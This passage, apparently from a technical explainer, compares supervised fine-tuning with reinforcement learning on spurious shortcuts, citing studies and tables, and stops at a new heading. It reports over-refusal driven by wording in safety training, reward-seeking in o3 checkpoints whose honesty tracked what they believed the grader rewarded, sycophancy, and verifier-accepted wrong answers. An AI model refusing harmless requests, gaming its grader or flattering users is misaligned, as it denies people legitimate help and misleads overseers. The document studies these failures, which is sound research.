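As a hypothetical illustration, if a model gives the example response a probability of q = 0.02, the supervised gradient is 50 times larger than the RL gradient. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains this by writing supervised fine-tuning as a special case of RL, in which the example response earns a reward of 1/q and every other response earns nothing. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) proves that the same relation holds for a simple classifier with several ways to write each answer. For the same weights and prompt, RL moves the classifier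 towards the right answer in the same direction as supervised fine-tuning, but the size of the step is multiplied by the probability of the right answer, which makes it smaller.

This matters for shortcuts because a model that follows one gives the right response a low probability on exactly the prompts that contradict it. Take the linear classifier that illustrated gradient starvation, and suppose the weight on the word "review" has reached 3.9 while the weight on the rating is still zero. The right response then has a probability of 0.98 on prompts that fit the shortcut and 0.02 on spurious-only prompts. At p = 0.05, the average pushes on the two weights are:

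| Method | Push on the weight of "review" | Push on the weight of the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.95 × 0.02 − 0.05 × 0.98 = −0.030 | 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98 = 0.068 |
| RL | 0.95 × 0.0196 − 0.05 × 0.0196 = 0.018 | 0.95 × 0.0196 + 0.05 × 0.0196 = 0.020 |

Supervised fine-tuning is already reducing the weight on the word, while RL is still increasing it. The weight on the rating catches up in both cases because it grows faster, but the gap closes 50 times more slowly in RL.

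The disadvantage is this large only after the model has learned the shortcut. A model that writes praise and complaints equally often starts at q = 0.5, where the RL gradient is half the supervised one. The film task also has a graded reward, so a lukewarm continuation of "3/10 review:" gets a higher reward than an enthusiastic one. The policy can therefore improve gradually without first sampling a clear complaint.

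However, the expected gradient is an average over many samples, and a real run may draw only a few. If GRPO samples eight responses at q = 0.02, the group includes a right one only about 15% of the time. Otherwise all eight responses earn the same reward, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the prompt. PPO compares each reward with a separate prediction, so it can still penalise a wrong response that scores below the prediction, but the comparison doesn't change the average gradient.

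GRPO divides each response's advantage by the standard deviation of its group's rewards, which gives rare successes more weight. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the standard deviation as 0.33 when one response in eight is right, so the division raises that response's advantage from 0.875 to 2.65. Averaged over all possible groups of eight, the gradient at q = 0.02 rises from about 0.017 to 0.050. In very large groups, the gradient approaches √(q(1 − q)), according to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026). At q = 0.02 this is 0.14, which is seven times the gradient without the division but still a seventh of the supervised gradient. A group with no right response still has no effect.

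The division doesn't favour counterexamples over other prompts, though, because √(q(1 − q)) is the same when q is 0.98 as when it is 0.02. In the linear classifier, the division would make both weights grow faster by the same factor. It also may not matter much in practice. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compared versions of GRPO on school maths problems, in short runs with a model of about a billion parameters. A version without the division or an adjustment for response length scored 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs, compared with 52.6% for the standard version. The study measured accuracy on ordinary problems, so its results don't show whether the division affects shortcuts.

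### How many successes does RL need?

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured how often a model has to succeed before RL teaches it a rare response. They trained small language models from scratch on 9 million text puzzles. In a typical puzzle, a key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer works. A failed key may just have jammed, so a good player tries it twice before switching to the hammer. The researchers then trained the models with a version of GRPO without the KL penalty or division by the standard deviation.

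When the models already switched from the key to the hammer fairly often, RL improved their choices about when to switch. For a lock that rarely changes, one failure is too early to switch, and the probability of using the hammer at that point fell from 22% to 10%. After two failures, when switching is the better choice, the probability rose from 56% to 77%. So RL doesn't always strengthen the familiar response, even when that response earns most of the rewards, as using the key did here.

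The result changed when the pre-training puzzles rarely showed the switch. When they showed it in 1 of 23 decisions after two failures, 9 of 10 runs with small groups learned to switch, but when they showed it in 1 of 232 or fewer, none of 90 runs did. In those runs, RL reduced the small probability that the starting model gave to the hammer by a quarter to a half.

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues could predict which runs would learn to switch by calculating, from the starting model's probabilities, how many groups should contain at least one attempt that used the hammer and won. The chance of learning was 10% with 10 such groups, 50% with about 35, and 90% with 80. More training helped because it produced more of these groups. At the 1-in-232 level, 15 of 20 runs learned to switch with four to eight times the budget. For the same number of attempts, larger groups did worse because further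 successes in a group add little to the first. Only 1 of 10 runs learned to switch with groups of 256, compared with 9 of 10 with groups of 4 or 16.

Trying the key out of habit isn't quite the same as following a spurious cue, but a counterexample in RL works similarly. It helps only if the model sometimes gives the right response and earns the reward. If the threshold of 35 applied to the film task, a model with q = 0.02 would need about 235 groups of eight on spurious-only prompts, or 4,700 training prompts at p = 0.05. This estimate is rough because the threshold changes with the learning rate, optimizer and model size.

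RL may also make good use of a small set of counterexamples. When the same 400 problems appeared eight times instead of once, the number of successful runs rose from 1 out of 10 to all 10. In supervised fine-tuning, repeating the same few examples may instead help the model memorise them as exceptions.

### Irrelevant habits in the example responses

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce everything about the example responses, including properties unrelated to correctness. Liang and colleagues give the example of answering 2 + 2 with "4", "four" or "The answer is 4". A teacher may prefer one of these, but a reward for correctness is the same for all three. They prove that if a classifier starts with no preference among equivalent answers, RL doesn't introduce one, while supervised fine-tuning gives it the teacher's preference.

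Such a preference can lead to wrong answers. The classifier picks the single response with the highest score. Suppose the teacher always words one answer the same way but varies the wording of the other. Training then concentrates its effect on one response for the first answer and spreads it over several for the second, so the classifier can choose the first answer on prompts where it is wrong, even though every training example was right. Liang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, supervised fine-tuning on a new task in this way creates errors on an old task the classifier had mastered, while RL creates none.

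The proof covers a linear classifier that starts with no preference, and it uses exact gradients instead of sampled responses. A language model has preferences from the start, and RL can strengthen whichever correct response it already favours. But a spurious feature of the examples should still affect supervised fine-tuning directly, and affect RL only if the reward depends on it or the model already has it.

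### Errors that spread from prompt to prompt

This advantage of RL depends on a reward that accepts only right responses. If the reward also accepts some wrong ones, a known result suggests that RL should at least not make them a larger share of what the model writes. With a KL penalty, the best possible policy gives each response a probability proportional to

π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β),

so two responses with the same reward keep the same odds as in the starting model. Suppose the starting model gives the right answer a probability of 40%, a wrong answer that the verifier accepts 10%, and rejected answers 50%. As β approaches zero, the rejected answers disappear and the other two rise to 80% and 20%. One in five accepted answers was wrong before training, and one in five still is. At this optimum, RL only filters the starting model's answers.

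*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) shows that real training can depart from the filter in both directions, because each gradient step changes weights that all the prompts share. When the verifier accepts a wrong answer on one prompt, the update can make the same answer more likely on other prompts. When the verifier rejects the answer, its reward is below average, and the update can make it less likely on other prompts too. An error should therefore become more common if it earns the reward on many prompts and less common if it earns it on few.

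They tested this with 64 multiplication prompts, one for each ordered pair of digits from 2 to 9. The model, a transformer with about 100,000 parameters, answered with a two-digit string, so they could calculate the exact probability of each of the 100 possible answers. For each prompt, the verifier accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. They kept the number of accepted wrong answers fixed and varied how many prompts shared the same one, from one to all 64. The *hack fraction*, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, started at about 0.128.

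After RL, the hack fraction was 0.025 when every prompt had its own wrong answer and 0.160 when all 64 prompts shared one. Accuracy rose from 44% to 97% in the first case and to 84% in the second. The difference in hack fraction between the two conditions is much clearer than the increase to 0.160, which is uncertain because the ten runs ranged from 0.02 to 0.56 and their median was 0.11, below the starting value.

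To check that shared weights caused this difference, Li and colleagues gave each prompt its own copy of the network. The hack fraction then hardly depended on how many prompts had the same wrong answer. It rose by 0.002 each time that number doubled, compared with 0.021 for the shared network.

The learning rate determined whether errors ended above or below their starting level. At three times the rate used for the main result, the hack fraction rose by 0.600 when all prompts had the same wrong answer, with an increase in all ten runs. Errors specific to one prompt still shrank at this rate but grew at the two highest rates. Wider acceptance led to more hacking at every learning rate at which training was stable. The same was true for GRPO with groups of eight, where the change in the hack fraction went from −0.103 to +0.663 as acceptance widened.

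A KL penalty pulled the model back towards the filter, which did harm when RL without it would have reduced the errors. When each prompt had its own wrong answer, a strong penalty (β = 0.3) kept the hack fraction from falling and lowered accuracy from 98% to 82%.

This experiment tests wrong answers that the verifier accepts, not cues in the prompt, and it has no supervised version for comparison. The network was tiny, and the researchers planted the errors before RL began. Something similar could happen with a prompt cue. In the film task at p = 0.05, praise earns the reward on about 90% of the prompts that contain "review", and training on those prompts could push the model towards praise on the remaining 10%. But prompts share weights in supervised training too, so this wouldn't by itself make RL worse. The same algorithm nearly removed some of the starting model's errors and multiplied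 others, so RL has no fixed effect on errors that the model already makes.

### Tests on language tasks

Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, planted spurious features in the training data for supervised fine-tuning, *direct preference optimization* (DPO) and *Kahneman–Tversky optimization* (KTO). DPO uses pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. KTO needs only single responses labeled good or bad. Both methods learn from a fixed set of responses, not from new ones that the model samples, so this isn't a test of RL. But like RL, they use information about which responses are worse.

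The researchers trained Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on nine datasets, each with the spurious pattern in either 10% or 90% of the data. These percentages measure how common the pattern is, not the spurious-only rate p. For example, in questions about a document, only the right answers contained a date. On several of the document tasks, supervised fine-tuning scored about 40% to 48% and the preference methods about 30% to 34%. In maths, the preference methods scored higher at both the 10% and 90% levels.

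These scores mostly show which method is better at which task. A model that relies on the spurious feature should lose accuracy between the 10% and 90% versions, but the results were inconsistent. In one maths task, where all the right answers in the spurious data lay between 1 and 5, the preference methods lost a little accuracy at 90%, while supervised fine-tuning sometimes gained. Unlike supervised fine-tuning, the preference methods also trained on the rejected answers, which had no date. This extra information could help a model learn the task or make the date look more important.

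Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, give the most striking result in favour of RL. They fine-tuned OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, on 361 versions of a set of worked solutions to school maths problems. They inserted mistakes of six kinds in all but one version. As the share of corrupted solutions rose from 0% to 100%, average accuracy fell from 43.61% to 13.80%, counting a problem as solved if either of two attempts was right. RL with GRPO then raised accuracy to about 60% at every level of corruption. The worst model ended only 1.83 percentage points below the one fine-tuned on clean solutions.

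However, GRPO used clean problems and rewarded correct final answers, while the supervised stage used only the corrupted solutions. Misra and colleagues didn't test whether more supervised fine-tuning on clean solutions would repair the model as well. The corrupted reasoning also differs from a shortcut because it usually leads to a wrong answer and so earns no reward. The study shows that RL can remove a habit that is rarely rewarded, which is easier than removing one that is nearly always rewarded.

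GRPO recovered even in the worst case, where supervised fine-tuning on corrupted data had left accuracy near zero, which seems to conflict with the argument about rare successes. The length of training may explain the recovery. Forty thousand steps with eight responses each give 320,000 attempts, so even a success rate of 1 in 5,000 would produce about 64 correct responses. The fault may also be easy to undo, since the largest drops in accuracy came from examples with correct reasoning and a wrong final answer.

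Some supervised fine-tuning was still useful. GRPO alone reached 35%, but it reached 69.3% after supervised fine-tuning on eight three-line examples, all with nonsensical sums. The examples can't have taught the model arithmetic, but they showed it the format that the answer checker required, so more of its right answers could earn a reward.

### Which conditions favour each method?

Supervised fine-tuning has the advantage when a model rarely gives the right response to a counterexample and someone can supply good examples. If the available examples share irrelevant habits, RL has the advantage, as long as the reward is accurate and the model already gives right responses fairly often. Neither method has a clear advantage against prompt-side shortcuts when the training data contains no counterexamples.

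Developers often train on examples first and then use RL, which can avoid the problem of rare successes. If a short supervised stage raises q from 0.02 to 0.2 on spurious-only prompts, the chance that a group of eight responses includes a right one goes from 15% to 83%. But the examples have to include such prompts. If they all fit the shortcut, the supervised stage can lower q instead, leaving RL with few right responses to learn from.

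## Do larger models and agents also follow the wrong cue?

The sentiment experiment used a small model and short planted prefixes, but the same kind of failure appears in game-playing agents, language models that use tools, and models trained to refuse harmful requests. In each case, the reward or example response is right on the training inputs, but the model learns to act on a cue other than the intended one.

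### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a platform game in which the player starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents with PPO on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin to random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

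The agents could still jump over obstacles and avoid enemies, so this is different from a failure in which an agent does nothing sensible in a new situation. Langosco and colleagues count a policy as misgeneralizing its goal if it earns low reward in the new environment and, on average,

p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ),

where τ is the sequence of states and actions that the policy produces. The left side is the probability of that sequence if the policy is pursuing some goal, and the right side is its probability if the policy is an arbitrary rule with no goal. In CoinRun, the coin is the target feature and the end of the level is the spurious feature. "Run to the right" earned full reward on every training level.

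The success rate alone can hide the problem, because an agent that runs to the right will often hit the coin by accident. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023) found that the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent that wasn't looking for the coin got it in 55.50%. The trained agent's small advantage could come from being better at staying alive rather than from having partly learned the right goal.

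A few counterexamples helped a lot. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of training levels, a spurious-only rate of at most 0.02, the agents went for the coin much more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level were enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. But in a maze game where a mouse had to reach cheese, Langosco and colleagues' agents kept heading for the usual corner until the cheese had appeared over quite a large region. So the amount of evidence needed depends on the task, as in the sentiment experiment.

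*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that ordinary reward maximisation is vulnerable to learning the wrong goal when training situations that distinguish it from the intended goal are rare enough, because a policy with the wrong goal then earns nearly the maximum reward. Google DeepMind (2022) trained an agent that could learn the right order for visiting a set of spheres by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert at test time with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following it, even though it could observe the negative reward it was getting.

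Which feature an agent will follow can be hard to predict. In another of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, agents trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. But in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, tested them on 276 pairs of objects, and found that shape usually mattered more than colour. As with the text features in Qwen3-1.7B, the preferences were consistent enough to rank. A single score for each object predicted which one the agents preferred in 90% of held-out pairs.

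Brown and Young trained most of their agents in two stages with different goals. After the second stage, the agents still assigned value to features of the first goal, even when the second goal lacked them. If the two goals shared a feature, that feature became stronger and the agents learned less about the new feature, a pattern that resembles gradient starvation. This could matter for language models, which developers also train in stages, but these agents were small image networks trained only on mazes.

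The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses the coin example to explain goal misgeneralization. By then there was also a closer equivalent of the sentiment experiment in a language model.

### A tag that triggers web searches

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7 billion parameters, to answer questions using web search and a Python interpreter. The training set had 500 factual questions, which benefit from search, and 500 maths questions, which benefit from Python. They added a meaningless tag to every question of one kind and left the other kind unchanged. They then trained the model with GRPO, giving a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

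Three of the tags suggested search: a label naming a web index as the question's source, the word "reference" in brackets, and an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags. Three others suggested programming: the header of a Python notebook cell, the first line of a Python script, and the word "code" in brackets. Each tag had its own training run.

To test for a shortcut, the researchers made counterfactual pairs from new questions, with and without the tag. The measure is

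ΔTool = (tool-call rate with the tag) − (tool-call rate without it),

applied to questions that don't need the tool. After training with search tags on the factual questions, the model searched far more often on maths questions that carried the tag. DeepMath is the source of the maths questions used in training, and GSM8K is a set of school maths problems that the model didn't train on.

| Tag in training | Search rate on DeepMath, with / without tag | Search rate on GSM8K, with / without tag |
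|---|---|---|
| Answer-format instruction | 23.4% / 1.7% | 9.5% / 0.0% |
| Web-index label | 22.6% / 2.7% | 40.1% / 0.9% |
| "Reference" | 9.5% / 1.8% | 21.3% / 1.2% |

The largest increase was 39.2 percentage points, for the web-index label on GSM8K. Before training, the model searched at most 0.4% of the time when given the same tags, so it had learned the association between the tags and searching during training.

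The largest shortcut had little effect on the accuracy of final answers. With the web-index label, the model searched on 40% of the school maths problems, but its accuracy was only 1.4 points lower than without the label (83.0% against 84.4%). The model can run an unnecessary search, ignore the results and still solve the problem. In the sentiment experiment, by contrast, following the wrong cue produced the wrong tone and lost reward. Here the reward depends on whether the answer is correct but not on whether a search was needed, so even training on tagged maths questions would only weakly discourage unnecessary searches.

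### Why did only some tags work?

The programming tags had no comparable effect. Yang and colleagues added them to the maths questions and looked for unnecessary Python calls on factual questions. Such calls increased by at most 5.2 points, compared with up to 5.3 points on the same kind of test for models trained without any tag.

The model improved at only one of the two tasks. During training, its validation accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but stayed between 45% and 50% on maths questions. Perhaps the model learns to associate a tag with a tool only if it learns to use the tool well. But the programming tags might also have been bad cues, so the researchers swapped the tags to test which explanation was right.

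| Questions with the tag in training | Tag fits the tool for those questions | Tag fits the other tool |
|---|---|---|
| Factual (task learned) | +7.7 to +39.2 | 0.0 to +3.5 |
| Maths (task not learned) | −0.3 to +5.2 | −1.2 to +2.2 |

The table shows the increase in unnecessary tool calls, in percentage points. A clear shortcut appeared only when the model had learned the task and the tag had a fitting meaning. Yang and colleagues conclude that competence with the tool makes the shortcut possible and that a fitting tag makes it much stronger.

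The second condition agrees with another result on language model agents. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) gave an agent a choice between two equally short paths through a grid, one of which had a useless key on it. The key influenced the agent's choice, possibly because keys usually mean progress in games. But "fitting" is a loose category, since the instruction about answer tags doesn't mention searching. The researchers counted it as a search tag because systems that retrieve documents often use that format, and it still raised searches on DeepMath more than the explicit web-index label did.

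The evidence for the first condition is also weak. The model learned only one of the two tasks, so the effect of competence can't be separated from the effects of other differences between factual questions with search and maths questions with Python. One possible explanation is that GRPO strengthens whatever the better responses in a group have in common. On a tagged factual question, responses that search tend to score higher than those that don't, so each update can strengthen the link between the tag and searching. If the model makes no progress on maths, there is less successful behaviour for the updates to link to a tag.

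If this is right, the model's progress during training matters more than its competence. A model that already searched whenever it needed to would get similar rewards for all its responses to a question, so it would have little opportunity to learn to associate the tag with the tool. Yang and colleagues didn't test a model like that.

### A reward for necessary tool use

Yang and colleagues removed the shortcut by changing the reward. A second language model, GPT-5 Nano, judged whether each tool call was necessary, meaning that a competent model couldn't answer the question without the tool. The new reward was

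R_total = R_task − 0.5 × (number of unnecessary tool calls).

With this reward, the model searched on at most 0.3% of maths questions, with or without the tag. Its accuracy on those questions was about as high as in the runs without a tag, and sometimes higher.

It isn't obvious why this worked. Every tagged question in training was factual, so the penalty never applied to the case that mattered, an unnecessary search on a tagged maths question. The model may have learned to consider whether a search is needed, or it may have learned to search less in general, since the judge could penalise searches on factual questions that a competent model could answer from memory. A low search rate on maths fits both explanations, so telling them apart would require checking whether the model still searches on factual questions when it needs to.

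All these results come from one training run per tag. Each run lasted only 30 updates of 64 questions, so the model saw each question about twice, and there was no KL penalty. Increases of 20 to 40 points are too large to be chance variation, since the search rate never changed by more than about 2 points in runs without a tag. Differences of 3 or 4 points, such as the largest effect of a swapped programming tag, could be chance.

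### How many counterexamples stopped the shortcut?

Yang and colleagues also varied the correlation, c, between the answer-format instruction and factual questions. They defined c as the share of tagged training questions that were factual, so at c = 0.8, one in five tagged questions was a maths question.

The results can be put on the same scale as the sentiment experiment. There, prompts with both features made up (1 − p)/2 of the data and spurious-only prompts made up p. Among all the prompts with the spurious feature, the share that also had the target was therefore

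c = ((1 − p)/2) / ((1 − p)/2 + p) = (1 − p)/(1 + p),

which gives p = (1 − c)/(1 + c).

| Correlation c | Equivalent p | Extra searches on DeepMath | Extra searches on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | +21.7 | +9.5 |
| 90% | 0.05 | +12.1 | +9.0 |
| 80% | 0.11 | +11.7 | +8.4 |
| 70% | 0.18 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | 0.25 | +1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 0.33 | +2.1 | +0.7 |

The shortcut disappeared between p = 0.11 and p = 0.18. This is within the range from the sentiment experiment, where reward on spurious-only prompts became high at p = 0.01, 0.05 or 0.5, depending on the features. So a 7-billion-parameter model with tools didn't need far more or far less contrary evidence than GPT-2.

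But the match is only approximate, because the formula assumes that the data are put together as in the sentiment experiment, while c describes only the tagged questions. If all 500 factual questions kept the tag, c = 0.8 would mean 125 tagged maths questions and c = 0.7 would mean 214, or 12.5% and 21% of the 1,000 questions. If the total number of tags were fixed at 500, there would be 100 and 150 tagged maths questions. Some factual questions would then have no tag, giving the model target-only examples that GPT-2 never had.

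The two experiments also measured different things. Cruz and colleagues looked for high reward on the counterexamples, while Yang and colleagues looked for the point where the tag stopped causing extra searches. A model could meet the second standard and still get many questions wrong. The comparison also changes if the number of counterexamples matters more than their share, because the tool-using model dropped the shortcut with roughly 150 to 210 counterexamples, while the change in the sentiment experiment's rating task came at about 1,229.

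The evidence for the sharp threshold comes from two single runs with one tag. Yang and colleagues say they don't know whether the threshold would be the same for other tags or longer training.

### Refusing because of the wording

Models can also learn the wrong cue from safety training. Developers want a model to refuse harmful requests, but those requests also tend to share certain words and a certain format. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) gives the example of a model that was trained on requests such as how to blow up a house and then refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. Researchers call refusing harmless requests *over-refusal*.

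Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DeShortcut-Align*, looked for two such shortcuts in *reasoning models*, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The first is relying on the chat template, the fixed text that marks where the user's message ends and the model's answer begins. If a model refuses because a request is harmful, removing the template shouldn't make it less safe. The second is relying on sensitive vocabulary, such as "exploit" or "vulnerability", which also appears in harmless requests.

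| Model | Safety training | Drop in defence without the template (points) | Harmless requests not fully answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | None | 1.2 | 1.7% |
| | Supervised | 12.8 | 48.7% |
| | GRPO | 6.5 | 74.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 14B | None | −1.3 | 3.0% |
| | Supervised | 7.6 | 45.0% |
| | GRPO | 11.7 | 42.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | None | 13.8 | 12.3% |
| | Supervised | 15.8 | 43.0% |
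| | GRPO | 13.5 | 34.0% |

"Defence" is the share of harmful requests that the model doesn't comply with. In the two DeepSeek models, safety training clearly made defence depend more on the template. In Qwen3-4B, the dependence existed before this training and hardly changed. Neither training method was consistently better.

The last column shows a large rise in over-refusal, but the harmless requests in these tests were all chosen to sound risky, so a model that had learned to refuse everything would also do badly on them. The 7B model still solved 91.8% of a set of maths problems after GRPO, compared with 92.8% before, so it had not learned to refuse everything. Sensitive wording is a plausible explanation for why it refused more of the harmless requests but still answered the maths problems.

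To test this, Liu and colleagues masked one word of a harmful request at a time and measured how much the probability of refusal changed. They then had GPT-4o write harmless requests around the most influential words and added these to the training data. Under supervised fine-tuning of the 7B model, over-refusal fell from 48.7% to 28.0%. Using randomly chosen words from the harmful requests instead also reduced it, to 35.3%. Particular trigger words seem to explain only part of the problem, and much of the benefit may come from training on related harmless requests, whichever words they are built around.

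During GRPO, the two shortcuts seemed to develop one after the other. In the first 40 steps, the reward rose quickly and the model relied more on the template. From step 40 to step 100, this reliance weakened while over-refusal kept rising. After that, the reward was close to its maximum and the training signal became very small. Liu and colleagues compare this to gradient starvation. A simpler explanation is that GRPO gets no training signal from a group of responses with equal rewards.

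A model can learn to refuse requests because of their topic and phrasing as well as their intent, even when they contain no sensitive word. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) removed only the harmful part of harmful training requests, so that a request for help with breaking into a filing cabinet became one about accessing it legally. Before safety training, an uncensored version of Llama 3 refused 3.6% of these harmless requests. After supervised fine-tuning on harmful requests alone, it refused all of the harmless requests. When training also included ordinary harmless requests, it refused 71%, and this fell to 45% when the researchers reworded the test requests until they had little in common with the originals.

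The form of the example response matters too. Kim and Kim split refusals into a stock statement ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") and a reason. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 256 safety examples and 1,024 ordinary ones. When the refusals contained both parts, the model answered 39% of the harmless but risky-sounding questions in one test set. When they contained only the reasons, it answered 71%, and it complied with 2% to 6% of harmful requests, depending on the test, compared with 2% when trained on both parts. A stock refusal is the same whatever the request, so the model can learn when to produce it from crude cues, but to write a reason it has to process what the request is about.

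*When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) found that safety classifiers, which are models that check other models' safety, tend to treat the wording of a refusal as a sign that a text is harmless. This is consistent with an imbalance in their training data.

### Does greater capability reduce the risk?

Greater capability seems to make some shortcuts less likely and others possible for the first time. Warstadt and colleagues' RoBERTa models needed fewer counterexamples after more pre-training, and larger models provide similar evidence. *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025) trained models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on one type of causal question and tested them on other types. Accuracy on the other types generally dropped less in larger models, with both supervised fine-tuning and RL with a verifier. The study did not plant a cue, so a larger model could still follow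 one if training made it useful.

RL with a verifier might also reduce models' reliance on spurious correlations by itself. *Semifactual Credit-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2026) cites evidence that it can, but notes that models remain sensitive to irrelevant information in maths problems.

Large models trained on large datasets still follow spurious cues. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 large vision-language models on 124 spurious patterns in questions about images, and even the best models at the time often relied on them. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* found signs that GPT-4o and Llama 4 rely on a correlation between sentence structure and subject area. These results are speculative, however, because nobody outside the companies can check whether the training data contained that correlation.

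Training robots on a large dataset may not prevent shortcut learning. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) studied policies that had learned by imitation from over a million recorded episodes. When told to put a spoon on a towel in a simulated scene, three of the policies tried to pick up a coke can instead. The dataset combines many smaller ones, each with its own cameras, rooms and tasks, so a policy can guess the likely task from how the scene looks. To test this directly, the researchers fine-tuned a policy on one instruction filmed from viewpoint A and another filmed from viewpoint B. When given the second instruction from viewpoint A, the policy carried out the first.

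They also worked out how strong this kind of correlation is. For two equally large datasets with no viewpoints or tasks in common, the normalised mutual information between viewpoint and task, which runs from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (each determines the other), is

4 / (C + 4),

where C adds up the variety of viewpoints and tasks within each dataset, in bits. If each dataset has one viewpoint and one task, C is 0 and the result is 1. With four equally common viewpoints and four tasks in each, C is 8 and the result falls to 1/3. But the viewpoint still always reveals which of the two datasets an episode came from. To remove that clue, the datasets have to overlap, with the same tasks filmed from the same viewpoints. More episodes of the same kind don't change the correlation at all.

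There are also reasons to expect more capable models to be at greater risk. Yang and colleagues found that their agent formed a shortcut only for the tool it learned to use well, and they suggest that improving an agent may make it more vulnerable. Their result comes from two tasks and one size of model, so it is better evidence about what happens while a model learns a skill than about large models in general. In Liu and colleagues' experiments with GRPO, the 14B model refused fewer harmless requests than the 7B model but depended more on the template.

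A stronger reason for concern is that capable models can detect cues that weaker ones can't. One such cue is what the *grader*, the system that assigns the reward, seems likely to reward. In training, this is usually the same as what the developers intended, so it can act as a spurious feature, like the end of the level in CoinRun. GPT-2 almost certainly couldn't represent its grader, so it couldn't use this shortcut.

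Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested for reward-seeking in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points of an RL run without safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader preferred one style of code and another authority, such as the user or the developer, preferred the opposite. The other set reversed these preferences. If a model writes whatever it believes the grader prefers, the two copies should write different code.

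The difference in the grader's favour generally grew from the early versions to the late ones. The difference between two other authorities, such as the user and the developer, stayed small, so the model hadn't just become more responsive to stated preferences in general. In two further tests, the late version's honesty depended much more than the early version's on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task.

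This result shows that RL can improve a model's abilities while also making it more sensitive to a cue that developers didn't intend it to follow. However, the experiment tested more RL on one model, so it doesn't show whether larger models are more sensitive too. The invented documents also made the grader's wishes unusually clear. A counterfactual pair for this cue is hard to construct because a prompt that openly changes the grader's preferences may make the model suspicious, so the researchers changed the model's beliefs through fine-tuning instead.

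## What happens when the reward itself pays for the shortcut?

In the sentiment experiment, GPT-2 lost reward when it praised a film rated 3/10, so every counterexample in training pushed it away from the shortcut. When the reward itself favours the shortcut, training lacks this correction. A model that pads its answers, or agrees with whatever the user believes, can then score well on every prompt, and more training strengthens the habit. A reward model can learn to favour a shortcut from its training data, and a verifier can reward one because its check is incomplete.

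### How a reward model learns from comparisons

Developers usually turn people's choices between pairs of responses into scores with the *Bradley–Terry model*, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives the probability that a person prefers response y₁ to response y₂ as

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a lead of 1 point means 73%, and a lead of 3 points means 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise

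−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)),

averaged over all the pairs. This is the logistic loss from the worked example of gradient starvation, with the difference in scores as the margin, so an easy property of the responses can starve a harder one in the same way.

Preference data record which response won but not why. Suppose the longer response wins 60% of the time because longer responses tend to contain more information. A reward model that could detect only which response is longer would minimise its loss by giving the longer one a bonus of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4 points. A reward model that could measure information wouldn't need this bonus, but length is much easier to detect. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) describes the result as ordinary shortcut learning.

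Agreement with the user can raise the score more directly. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites an analysis of human preference data by Sharma and colleagues, which found that people are more likely to prefer responses that match the user's views. A reward model that picks up this preference has learned what the raters prefer correctly, but the developers wanted something else, so cleaner labels from the same raters wouldn't help. The tendency to endorse a user's beliefs, even wrong ones, is called *sycophancy*.

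Researchers can estimate how much each property of a response adds to its reward score. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, had GPT-4 label 19 features of the responses in a public dataset of 160,800 comparisons, then fitted a reward model's scores to those labels. By this estimate, harmlessness added 2.09 points and eloquence added 0.81, on a scale from about −8.5 to 6.2. In an earlier version of the reward model, which had not trained on this dataset, harmlessness lowered the score by 0.85 points and eloquence raised it by 1.40. So training on the comparisons taught the model to reward harmlessness, as the developers intended, and reduced the bonus for eloquence without removing it.

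### How a policy learns to pad

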